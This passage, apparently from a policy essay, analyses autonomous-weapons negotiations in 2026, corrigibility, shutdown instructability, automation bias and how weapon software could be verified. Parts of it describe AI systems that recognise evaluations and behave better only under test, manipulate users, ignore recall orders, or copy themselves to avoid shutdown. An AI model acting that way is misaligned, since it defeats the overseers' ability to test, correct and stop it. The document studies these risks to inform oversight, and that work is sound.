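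In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Under that wording, a commander could have met the standard by launching a weapon carefully and sincerely, with no means of influencing it afterwards. Many delegations objected, and the group eventually settled on "control and human judgement", which kept the word "control" but no longer attached "human" to it. Italy understands the agreed concepts as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting. Türkiye reads them as requiring neither a new legal standard nor constant direct control.

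The same transcript suggests that the report also lost some practical detail. Panama regretted the absence of some measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the elements that were absent or needed more discussion. Türkiye had cited such a measure, in paragraph 36(d), a few hours before the adoption, so France's remark suggests that it may have been weakened or removed during the last evening of talks.

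The older phrase is still used outside the negotiations. In the title of a November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urges states to "preserve meaningful human control". UNODA (2026) lists a side event at the GGE's final session that was partly about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. For an autonomous system they set two conditions:

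- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A drone that misidentifies an ambulance as a troop carrier and attacks it fails the first condition, because the people who deployed the drone had a decisive reason not to attack. The second condition can fail even if everyone involved is competent. Suppose the engineers understand the software but don't know where the army will use it, while the commander knows the location but not what confuses the software. The strike may then not trace back to anyone who understood enough of the risk. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly describes users'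 functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control.

Neither condition mentions an off switch. A drone that recognised every ambulance and broke off its attack by itself could satisfy the tracking condition even if it ignored radio commands. A working stop button alone would not give an operator meaningful control. This account therefore demands less obedience than corrigibility does, but much more understanding.

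### Obedience, vigilance and caution

AI safety researchers have also studied what people have to contribute for an off switch to be useful. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control*, define "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility that has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human orders a shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any other systems it has created.
- Vigilance: the human orders a shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, they should expect letting the system continue to be worse than stopping it.
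- Caution: the system never puts people in a position where shutting it down would be expected to leave them worse off than a neutral baseline.

The system must be obedient and cautious, and must ensure that the human is vigilant. Let U be the value of the outcome to the human, and U₀ its value if the system shuts down. Caution requires E[U₀] ≥ 0, where E is the expected value and 0 is the neutral baseline. Meeting all three requirements guarantees that E[U] ≥ 0.

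The proof has two cases. If continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human orders a shutdown and the obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of stopping. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. The overall expected value is therefore at least E[U₀], which is zero or above under the caution condition.

Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable and so avoiding shutdown. Suppose a drone obeys every stop order by cutting its engine, but has chosen a route over a crowded town. Its operator might let a doubtful mission continue because stopping the drone would drop it on a market. The drone would be obedient and the operator's choice sensible, but the drone's route would have left the operator with two bad options.

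Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as "a joint property of the agent and human", so the same machine can satisfy the definition with one operator and fail it with another. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, depends partly on what the machine attempts. For instance, it must not try to deceive its programmers. A machine can meet that condition even if its operator never reads its honest warnings. Human error, which gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to stop deferring, can also defeat the purpose of a robot that always defers.

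Carey and Everitt also distinguish good results from control. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but has worked out the user's values well enough to shut down exactly when it should. They call this chatbot "shutdown aligned". It benefits a user who cares only about the conversation, but if the user came to want obedience for its own sake, they would be better off with the chatbot switched off. Carey and Everitt prove that only a system that is obedient and ensures vigilance stays at least as good as a shut-down one through every such change of mind, provided the change doesn't make the user less vigilant.

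A weapon that reliably spared ambulances but disregarded its commander would be the military equivalent of that chatbot. It might satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, but it would behave well only as long as its software kept making the right decisions. The commander would have no way to stop it for a reason the software didn't recognise, such as a secret ceasefire negotiation.

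The definition of vigilance is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the information the operator has. If an operator sees only a blurred shape and has no reason to suspect an ambulance, letting the drone continue counts as vigilant. The guarantee covers only what the operator should expect given that information, so many strikes could still go wrong. The GCSP's standard is more demanding here because it requires the person to understand the context. Vigilance and caution are also hard to build into a machine because both depend on what is actually good for people. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could specify that exactly would have much less need for an off switch.

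### An obedient weapon with an inattentive operator

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, by missing problems it doesn't report or by following its advice when better evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some students had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always accurate.

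Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students working without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. In both cases, they had the correct information in front of them.

A simplified example shows what this could do to control over a perfectly corrigible drone. Suppose one in five of the vehicles it selects is an ambulance, the operator's camera clearly shows the red cross, and the drone stops whenever the operator tells it to. A correct strike is worth 10, a strike on an ambulance costs 90, and stopping is worth 0. If the operator fails to stop a share e of the attacks on ambulances, and never stops a correct one, the average value per target is

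0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 × e = 8 − 18e

With perfect human attention, the drone is worth 8 per target. Its value becomes negative when the error rate exceeds about 44%. At the students' rate of 65%, its value is −3.7, so it would be better not to fly it, even though it has never disobeyed a command.

Students in a laboratory are not trained weapon crews, so the 65% is not an estimate for any army. But training can teach people to trust a system too much. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot's operators had been trained to trust its software.

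Most remedies for automation bias don't involve the weapon's goals. An army could assign fewer drones to each operator, show the camera image before the software's recommendation, or insert false recommendations in exercises to test whether operators catch them. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 covered some of this. Under the draft, states "should" take measures against automation bias "as much as possible", and provide understandable interfaces and training on what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. A corrigible weapon would help by honestly reporting its uncertainty, but an operator who has stopped checking recommendations may ignore that report too.

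### A controlled mine that accepts no orders

UNIDIR (2022) lists three widely accepted ways of controlling an autonomous weapon. People can set limits on the weapon, control the environment in which they use it, or interact with it while it operates. Corrigibility matters most for the third, which people don't use with every weapon.

Suppose an officer buries an anti-vehicle mine in a disused runway inside a fenced and guarded base. Only vehicles above 30 tonnes set it off, and its battery runs out after 72 hours. The officer has checked that no civilian vehicles are inside the fence, understands how the mine works and is responsible for what it does. Because the mine has no receiver, nobody can stop or correct it remotely, so it fails the first requirement of corrigibility. The officer can still predict its effects more accurately than many drone operators with a reliable radio link can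 predict the effects of their drones.

Not everyone would agree that this is human control. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* reports a proposal for control in two steps, in which a person must understand the situation, including the state of the weapon and its environment, and be able to intervene at all times. The officer at the base meets the first requirement but not the second. Italy's phrase "directly or indirectly" would probably include the mine, as would the ICRC's focus on control over a weapon's effects.

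The case for calling the mine controlled depends on the fence. The mine responds to the reasons the officer had when laying it, but not to anything that happens afterwards. If a ceasefire begins after ten hours, the guards have to keep heavy vehicles off the runway for the remaining 62 hours. This is manageable for one runway, but it would be impossible for a drone that searches 20 kilometres of public road, because no officer could decide in advance who will be driving there.

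Requiring human control therefore implies part of corrigibility for some weapons. If a weapon's lawful use depends on someone intervening during the mission, its software must not obstruct the intervention, whether or not a treaty mentions software. But the requirement wouldn't necessarily make the weapon repair its own stop mechanism or let engineers change what it has learned, as full corrigibility would.

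### Whose orders should a weapon obey?

The definition of corrigibility refers to "authorised overseers". It is fairly clear who they are in a laboratory where the programmers own the system. It is less clear for a weapon, which has a manufacturer, a commander and an operator on shift, any of whom an enemy might try to impersonate. The GGE's draft required a responsible chain of command but did not specify whose order prevails if two people in that chain disagree.

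An enemy who captures the controls is harder to exclude than one who forges orders. If an enemy seizes a control vehicle with its cryptographic keys still loaded, or forces an officer to enter commands, every order will pass an authenticity check, because the check verifies the key, not the loyalty of the person using it. One answer is to require more authorisation for orders that can do more harm. Any operator in the chain could stop a drone, but sending it to a new area might take two officers in different places, so a captor with one key couldn't redirect it. Stopping a missile defence system might also require two officers, since switching it off can itself kill people.

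Another difficulty is that a hacker who can alter the software could replace the list of authorised people and become the overseer. The weapon would then be corrigible to the hacker. The list therefore needs to be protected by something outside the software that uses it.

The hardest case is a legitimate commander who gives an unlawful order. Under customary international law, combatants must disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. This duty matters in practice because a commander who wants to destroy a village usually needs many soldiers, and some may refuse. With 50 fully obedient drones, the commander may need only one willing operator. On this argument, a weapon that always obeys its commander is more dangerous than one with limits, so restraint must sometimes override obedience. Carey and Everitt accept the general point, writing that designers must add constraints that reduce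 a user's control when requests are unreasonable or harmful.

Such constraints don't have to involve machine ethics. Participants at the GGE's 2017 meeting disagreed about whether anyone could program a machine with ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*. A drone needs only a map to avoid striking the listed coordinates of hospitals, although it would also avoid them in the rare case where the law allowed a strike.

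Defenders of corrigibility can reply that refusing to attack is different from refusing to stop. A drone can decline an order to bomb a hospital and still obey every order to break off, so most useful restraint is compatible with human shutdown. Restraint and shutdown conflict only when the stop order is itself criminal. For example, if a commander tried to switch off the air defences around a refugee camp so that an ally could bomb it, a system with good judgement would keep running.

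But a system that may refuse wicked stop orders has to recognise them. Suppose one stop order in 1,000 is wicked, and the software always detects it but also misjudges 2% of the legitimate ones. In 1,000 orders, it would rightly refuse one and wrongly refuse about 20. As with ordinary recall orders, it would be most likely to refuse when it had misread the situation. For most weapons, the better rule is to let the software block attacks but never a verified stop order, and to rely on human safeguards, such as a second officer, against the abuse of stop orders.

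Restraint also conflicts with the part of corrigibility that lets overseers change a system's goals or design. A commander whose drone will not bomb a hospital could ask engineers to delete the hospital from its map, and a corrigible drone would allow the change. To prevent this, a state would have to let the commander stop the drone but allow only a separate body to loosen its limits, after a legal review. This would also delay correcting honest mistakes, such as a hospital marked in the wrong place.

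The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that this outside authority can be heavily contested. Varella recounts that the US government responded to the company's refusal by designating it a "supply chain risk". Jessica Dorsey and four other scholars later argued that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly rules out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit would bind an individual officer, but the Pentagon could loosen the part based on its own policy by changing that policy.

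## Could anyone check that a weapon meets these criteria?

An inspector could confirm that a drone has a radio receiver and a self-destruct timer, and could test both. It is much harder to tell whether the drone's software will make it stop when ordered to in combat. No single part of a trained model determines this, so an inspector has to infer it from how the drone behaves.

### What evidence an inspector could use

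| Criterion | Evidence of compliance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can stop the weapon | An abort link that works in a demonstration | Whether it works under jamming, and whether the software obeys in combat |
| The weapon stops by itself | A timer on a separate circuit | Very little |
| It does not learn or change its mission | A locked model, and a memory that engineers erase after each flight | Whether the model learned the right goal in the first place |
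| People can anticipate and limit its effects | Test records, a small battery | Its behaviour in conditions nobody tested |
| People control it | Command logs, training records | Whether the operator was paying attention |
| It accepts shutdown | Its behaviour in trials | Whether it behaves the same way outside trials |

Timers are the easiest to check. Inspectors could pick 3,000 at random from an army's stock and run them. If none failed, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the stock would fail, a rate similar to the CCW's standard for some scattered mines. A timer works much the same way on a workbench as in the air, so the result should hold in combat. Inspectors could test battery capacity with a similar method.

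How well an inspector can check an abort link depends on its wiring. If the link cuts power to the motor through a circuit that bypasses the flight computer, the inspector can trace that circuit and doesn't need to examine the software. If the abort order goes to the planning software, a successful demonstration shows only that the software carried out the order in that test.

Inspectors could check that a model is locked by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. The inspectors would record the approved model's hash and later compare it with the hash of the model on the drone, without seeing the model. They would need a trustworthy device to calculate the drone's hash, because a drone could be programmed to report the old code while running a new model. A match would show only that nobody had changed the model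 since it was approved, so the drone that learned to attack convoys would pass.

Checking China's evolution criterion requires a record of what people expected the weapon to do. Without one, a government could say afterwards that it had expected whatever the weapon learned. A developer could create this record by listing the weapon's expected functions before trials and depositing a sealed, dated copy. On the cumulative reading of China's ban, which covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a government could clear a weapon by disproving one of them, for instance by demonstrating a working abort link. This reading makes the ban fairly easy to verify, largely because it prohibits so few weapons.

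### States review their own weapons

The main check is a national legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government or military lawyers usually conduct the review, with advice from engineers, doctors and officers. According to a note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on UNODA's page for the 2026 meetings, these reviews take place during procurement, when an army also specifies how people will interact with the weapon. This is a good time to demand an abort link because the army can still refuse to buy the weapon.

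Joining the protocol doesn't guarantee that a state conducts reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that some parties have no review procedures, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings, and governments have reasons to keep them secret. An honest review of a drone would describe the conditions in which the drone mistakes a bus for an army truck, and an enemy could then create those conditions. The review might also reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial confidentiality. The United Kingdom considered this exchange the most valuable part of the measure because it could build confidence in other states'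 standards. But a state could explain its review methods in full without showing that any particular weapon had passed.

Sari warned on EJIL: Talk! that reviews could also become much larger if they have to cover a network's sensors and software as well as its weapons. A network with ten types of sensor, five analytical programs and eight types of weapon has 400 possible combinations of sensor, program and weapon, and an army is unlikely to test them all.

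### When the software changes after the review

Suppose a software setting makes a drone show its operator each target and wait for approval before firing. An update then changes that setting so that the drone fires if it gets no answer within ten seconds. The drone no longer needs anyone's approval to fire, but its body, camera and radio are the same as before, and the operator's screen still has an approval button.

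*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) is a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban. Gubrud and Altmann warned that a single software switch could make a weapon fully autonomous. They saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare this option for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

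Under the December draft, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE, recommended deleting "significant" because the word could permit lenient interpretations. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. Some delegations wanted to remove the provision on modified weapons or merge it with the one on new weapons, while Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it. The United Nations transcript of Türkiye's closing statement mentions legal reviews but doesn't show whether this provision survived.

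Whichever adjective a definition uses, somebody has to decide which updates to review. If a drone is updated every week and one team needs three weeks for each review, the team can review about 17 of the year's 52 updates, and the developer will probably have a large say in which ones.

An army could make that choice less arbitrary by putting the functions that request approval, receive stop orders and enforce boundaries into a small, separate program. Every change to that program would require a full review, and a hash would expose any unreported change. Engineers could update the image recognition more often, with fewer tests each time. They would still need those tests, because an update that makes a drone classify school buses as armoured vehicles can be as dangerous as one that removes the approval step.

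### What a good test record can hide

Before the GGE's final session, the ICRC asked states to keep a requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable" environments, but the word "variable" was then removed from the draft. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected that an army could now test a weapon in a few settings unlike those in which it would be used. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", because an army may have other ways to find out how a weapon performs.

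Stop Killer Robots was more pessimistic, arguing that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. This seems too strong, since the CoinRun and maze experiments used simulations to show that agents had learned the wrong goals. However, they did so only because the researchers knew which feature to vary.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A tester could still measure those four qualities, but the text doesn't give other states an agreed standard to ask about.

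Testing becomes less informative if a system can recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, and an autonomous weapon is more like an agent than a chatbot.

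Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review for governments, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

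These were language models. A drone's image classifier may have no comparable ability, but a weapon that used a more general model to plan might. Suppose its software obeys every recall order when it recognises a trial and ignores 10% of orders otherwise. If it recognises 80% of trials, it will ignore about 20 orders in 1,000 trials, so the inspector would record a failure rate of 2% when the rate in combat is 10%. If it recognised every trial, the inspector would record no failures, and more testing would only increase their confidence in that wrong result.

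Software can behave differently during a test without being intelligent. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. A government that wanted to deceive inspectors could write similar software for a drone.

An army could better test its own drones by recalling a few real missions at random. The software could not recognise these recalls as tests, because the orders would be real. If the drones ignored 10% of orders, 29 random recalls would give the army a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a rate of one recall per 100 missions, that would take 2,900 missions. The army would lose some strikes it wanted, but a drone that ignored the order would at least be attacking a target its commander had considered lawful.

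### Checking each attack afterwards

Other states would learn nothing from those recalls unless they could trust the army's records. Gubrud and Altmann designed a system for this problem. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, so they proposed checking whether a person had ordered a particular attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the commander.
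2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, calculates a hash of that record and stores it with the time of the firing command.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, while the state keeps the records themselves.

If someone later suspects that the weapon acted alone, the organisation can ask for the record of that attack. An altered record will not match its hash. If the weapon fired before the recorded command, the command could not have caused the shot. The organisation's database would be of little use to a spy, because hashes don't reveal tactics.

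The hash can't show that the record was true when the box sealed it, and a state could keep some weapons out of the scheme. A loitering munition also destroys its glass box when it hits the target, leaving only the console's evidence.

The scheme also tests whether a human chose each target, though a LAWS by definition doesn't need a human to do so. Checking the termination criterion would require the boxes to record when an operator sent a stop order, when the weapon received it and when the attack ended. Investigators could then tell whether the order never arrived or the software didn't act on it. A drone that avoided stop orders by flying behind hills would be harder to catch, although analysts with hundreds of logs might notice that it lost contact suspiciously often.

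Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a more modest version at the GGE, in which states would keep operational logs that let them review how a weapon functioned. The logs would help an honest government investigate an accident, but the proposal would not give other governments access to them.

### Methods designed for data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six overlapping layers of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would use them to check that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing.

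There are six layers so that a cheat has to evade all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer missed a violation 30% of the time, independently of the others. All six would then miss it less than 0.1% of the time, while the three that rely on people would together miss it about 2.7% of the time. Real layers would not be fully independent, since a government that intimidates whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, whereas the other three need relatively little preparation.

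The technical layers would probably miss most weapons. They are meant to detect projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A drone may run its model on one small computer, and engineers can train an image classifier with far fewer chips. The technical layers might detect the training of a large general model that later plans missions for many drones. Whistleblowers and interviews are more useful for weapons, because an engineer who removed an approval step knows about it even if the drone looks the same.

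### Would governments accept inspections?

Sceptics doubt that states will let anyone inspect their weapons' software, and what states have said in the negotiations supports that doubt. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the GGE's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, which would leave inspectors with no common standard. Even Gubrud and Altmann expected states to find a search of their software far too intrusive.

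The usual reply is that arms treaties can work with little verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely on national reports and on procedures for investigating suspected violations. A civil society monitor also tracks compliance independently.

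These precedents are less useful for autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little military advantage when they renounced blinding lasers, and a doctor can recognise the injuries the lasers cause. But autonomy can be very valuable when an enemy is jamming radio links, and an autonomous strike may leave the same crater as one that an operator approved.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that inspectors don't have to catch every violation, because records of attacks, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make cheating too risky for an uncertain military benefit. In their 2013 paper they added that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. This is persuasive for a large swarm programme in peacetime, but less so for a country at war, which can hide combat tests of new software among thousands of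 supervised strikes.

Armies at war can also inspect each other's drones without consent, by capturing them and taking them apart. Engineers could tell from an unexploded drone whether it had a receiver and a separate timer. They would have more trouble with its software, which the manufacturer may have encrypted or programmed to erase itself. An enemy could therefore check compliance with a rule that requires a separate timer, even if the state that built the drone never admitted an inspector.

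## Could the criteria anchor broader agreements on AI?

Negotiators could probably reuse one of the weapons criteria, that people can stop a system, in wider agreements on AI. Similar requirements already exist for other military AI and, in the European Union, for civilian AI. The other weapons criteria are harder to reuse, because lethality and indiscriminate killing make little sense as tests for software that runs a power grid. Good wording achieves little unless governments commit to it, and in November 2026 the parties to the CCW could not agree even to negotiate binding rules on weapons.

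### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference gave the GGE a new two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the instrument should set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states can implement them. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. Its report will recommend a legal form for the text, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

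This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could only formulate elements of an instrument. The conference also endorsed the 2026 elements. According to 日本時事新聞, these include the ability to stop or neutralise a weapon where feasible, as one measure for complying with IHL. The deactivation measure that delegates disputed in September therefore seems to have remained, with a qualifier much like the one the United States had proposed.

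The parties had several more ambitious plans before them, including one from seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) and another from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Plan | Type of text | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
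| Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also saw no demonstrated need for new legal limits on LAWS. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the five-year American timetable and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

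Russia, which holds that existing IHL already governs these weapons, had more basic objections. It blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2:00, the draft still had the group "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, nevertheless told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The group can still discuss a two-tier approach, but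 the mandate no longer commits it to one.

How large the majority in favour of binding rules is depends on the question:

- In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China.
- Campaigners have recorded 130 states as supporting a binding instrument in general, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).
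- The same monitors counted 76 states that would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.
- Halfway through the Review Conference, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was 98, which according to Jurist includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

An "instrument" need not be binding, so the largest number overstates support for a treaty. France and Germany, for example, joined 40 other parties in calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, in a working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). A year later, according to Bot Mutiny, both were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. China abstained in October but was among the states that said they would support or accept a new protocol.

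### A stopping rule for all military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the best evidence that a stopping rule can extend beyond weapons. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it accept that they should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to respond by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior".

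The declaration covers much more than LAWS. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal note, quotes a definition of AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". That definition includes an army's logistics software. The declaration's safeguard would apply if the software began sending fuel to the wrong bases, but nothing in the CCW would.

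The declaration's reference to "unintended behavior" is also closer to AI safety than most of the GGE's wording, because it concerns a system that has itself gone wrong, as a misaligned one has. This differs from a case where a ceasefire begins and a commander wants to recall a drone that is working perfectly. But the clause relies on the fault becoming visible, and on the faulty system still responding when people try to switch it off.

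More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia, and it is not binding. The United States promoted it partly as an alternative to a weapons treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it, while ignoring the dangers of faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. The second concern is a good reason to have rules on other AI systems too, but it is a weak argument against binding rules on weapons, since a government could support both.

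### What Trump and Xi wrote down

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen during the week of the Review Conference. Accounts of what they agreed differ in strength:

- In writing: China's account of the meeting includes the principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
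- In remarks: Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

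At the Review Conference, the United States likewise said that the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

Xi and President Joe Biden set a firmer precedent when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments recorded in their written accounts that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrow and non-binding, but each side can quote the other's text, which neither can do with Bessent's remark.

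China's 2026 written phrase is broader and matches the English wording of its 2022 description of acceptable weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time. If Chinese diplomats read it the same way for AI in general, it would include a shutdown requirement. So far it is a principle with no agreed test, and the United States has rejected the term "human control" in Geneva.

### Practice for harder agreements

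Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, is among those who argue that rules on autonomous weapons would build habits useful for wider agreements on AI. A treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would give diplomats experience in defining autonomy, give military lawyers a reason to examine trained models, and get rival governments talking regularly about software failures. A government that had agreed how to log a stop order on a drone would find it easier to discuss logs for an AI agent that runs a port.

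The ICRC recently made a more direct connection. In its statement after the conference, it cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users as a reason for urgent rules on autonomous weapons, 日本時事新聞 reported. The humanitarian and AI safety cases therefore share a premise, although the ICRC still wants a treaty about weapons.

Negotiators can also learn bad habits, which weakens the argument from habit. The few states that oppose binding rules on weapons have had more than a decade of practice in delaying them, and the technology has meanwhile reached the battlefield. Max Tegmark, who chairs Aguirre's institute, complained that states had decided it was enough to keep talking for a fourteenth year. The talks have still given diplomats a shared vocabulary and a record of their discussions on problems such as how much change to a system is "material". That is useful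 preparation, but much less than the treaty the argument assumes.

### What a narrow ban leaves outside

A narrow definition can make everything outside it look acceptable. Suppose a general AI treaty copied China's cumulative approach and banned only systems that at once cannot be stopped, learn beyond expectations and harm people indiscriminately. A company whose AI agent copied itself to other servers to avoid shutdown could point out that the agent had harmed nobody, so it was not a system governments had found unacceptable. Before the treaty, critics could at least have argued that no agreed standard existed.

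The GGE's rules also apply mainly to the use of a weapon. That fits the law of armed conflict, because weapons do their harm when they are used. A capable AI model, though, can cause harm before anyone formally deploys it, for instance if it escapes a test environment, so rules for such models would have to begin with training and testing. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows that the humanitarian side wants rules to cover development too, but the GGE dropped its provision on making and stockpiling unlawful LAWS before it adopted the elements.

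Major powers might also treat a weak text as the upper limit for other AI rules. If the GGE produces non-binding guidelines in 2028, a government that dislikes regulation could ask why civilian software needs a stricter rule than a weapon. Supporters of a treaty are already considering talks outside the CCW to avoid this. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for such talks, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). States negotiated their bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, without the United States or Russia.

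A treaty of that kind could have stronger wording, since no opponent could veto it. But it would be less useful as an anchor for AI, because the United States and China have most of the leading AI developers and could both stay outside it. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that a protocol binds only the states that join, so Japan could end up with duties its neighbours do not share.

### Did the ban on blinding lasers hold and spread?

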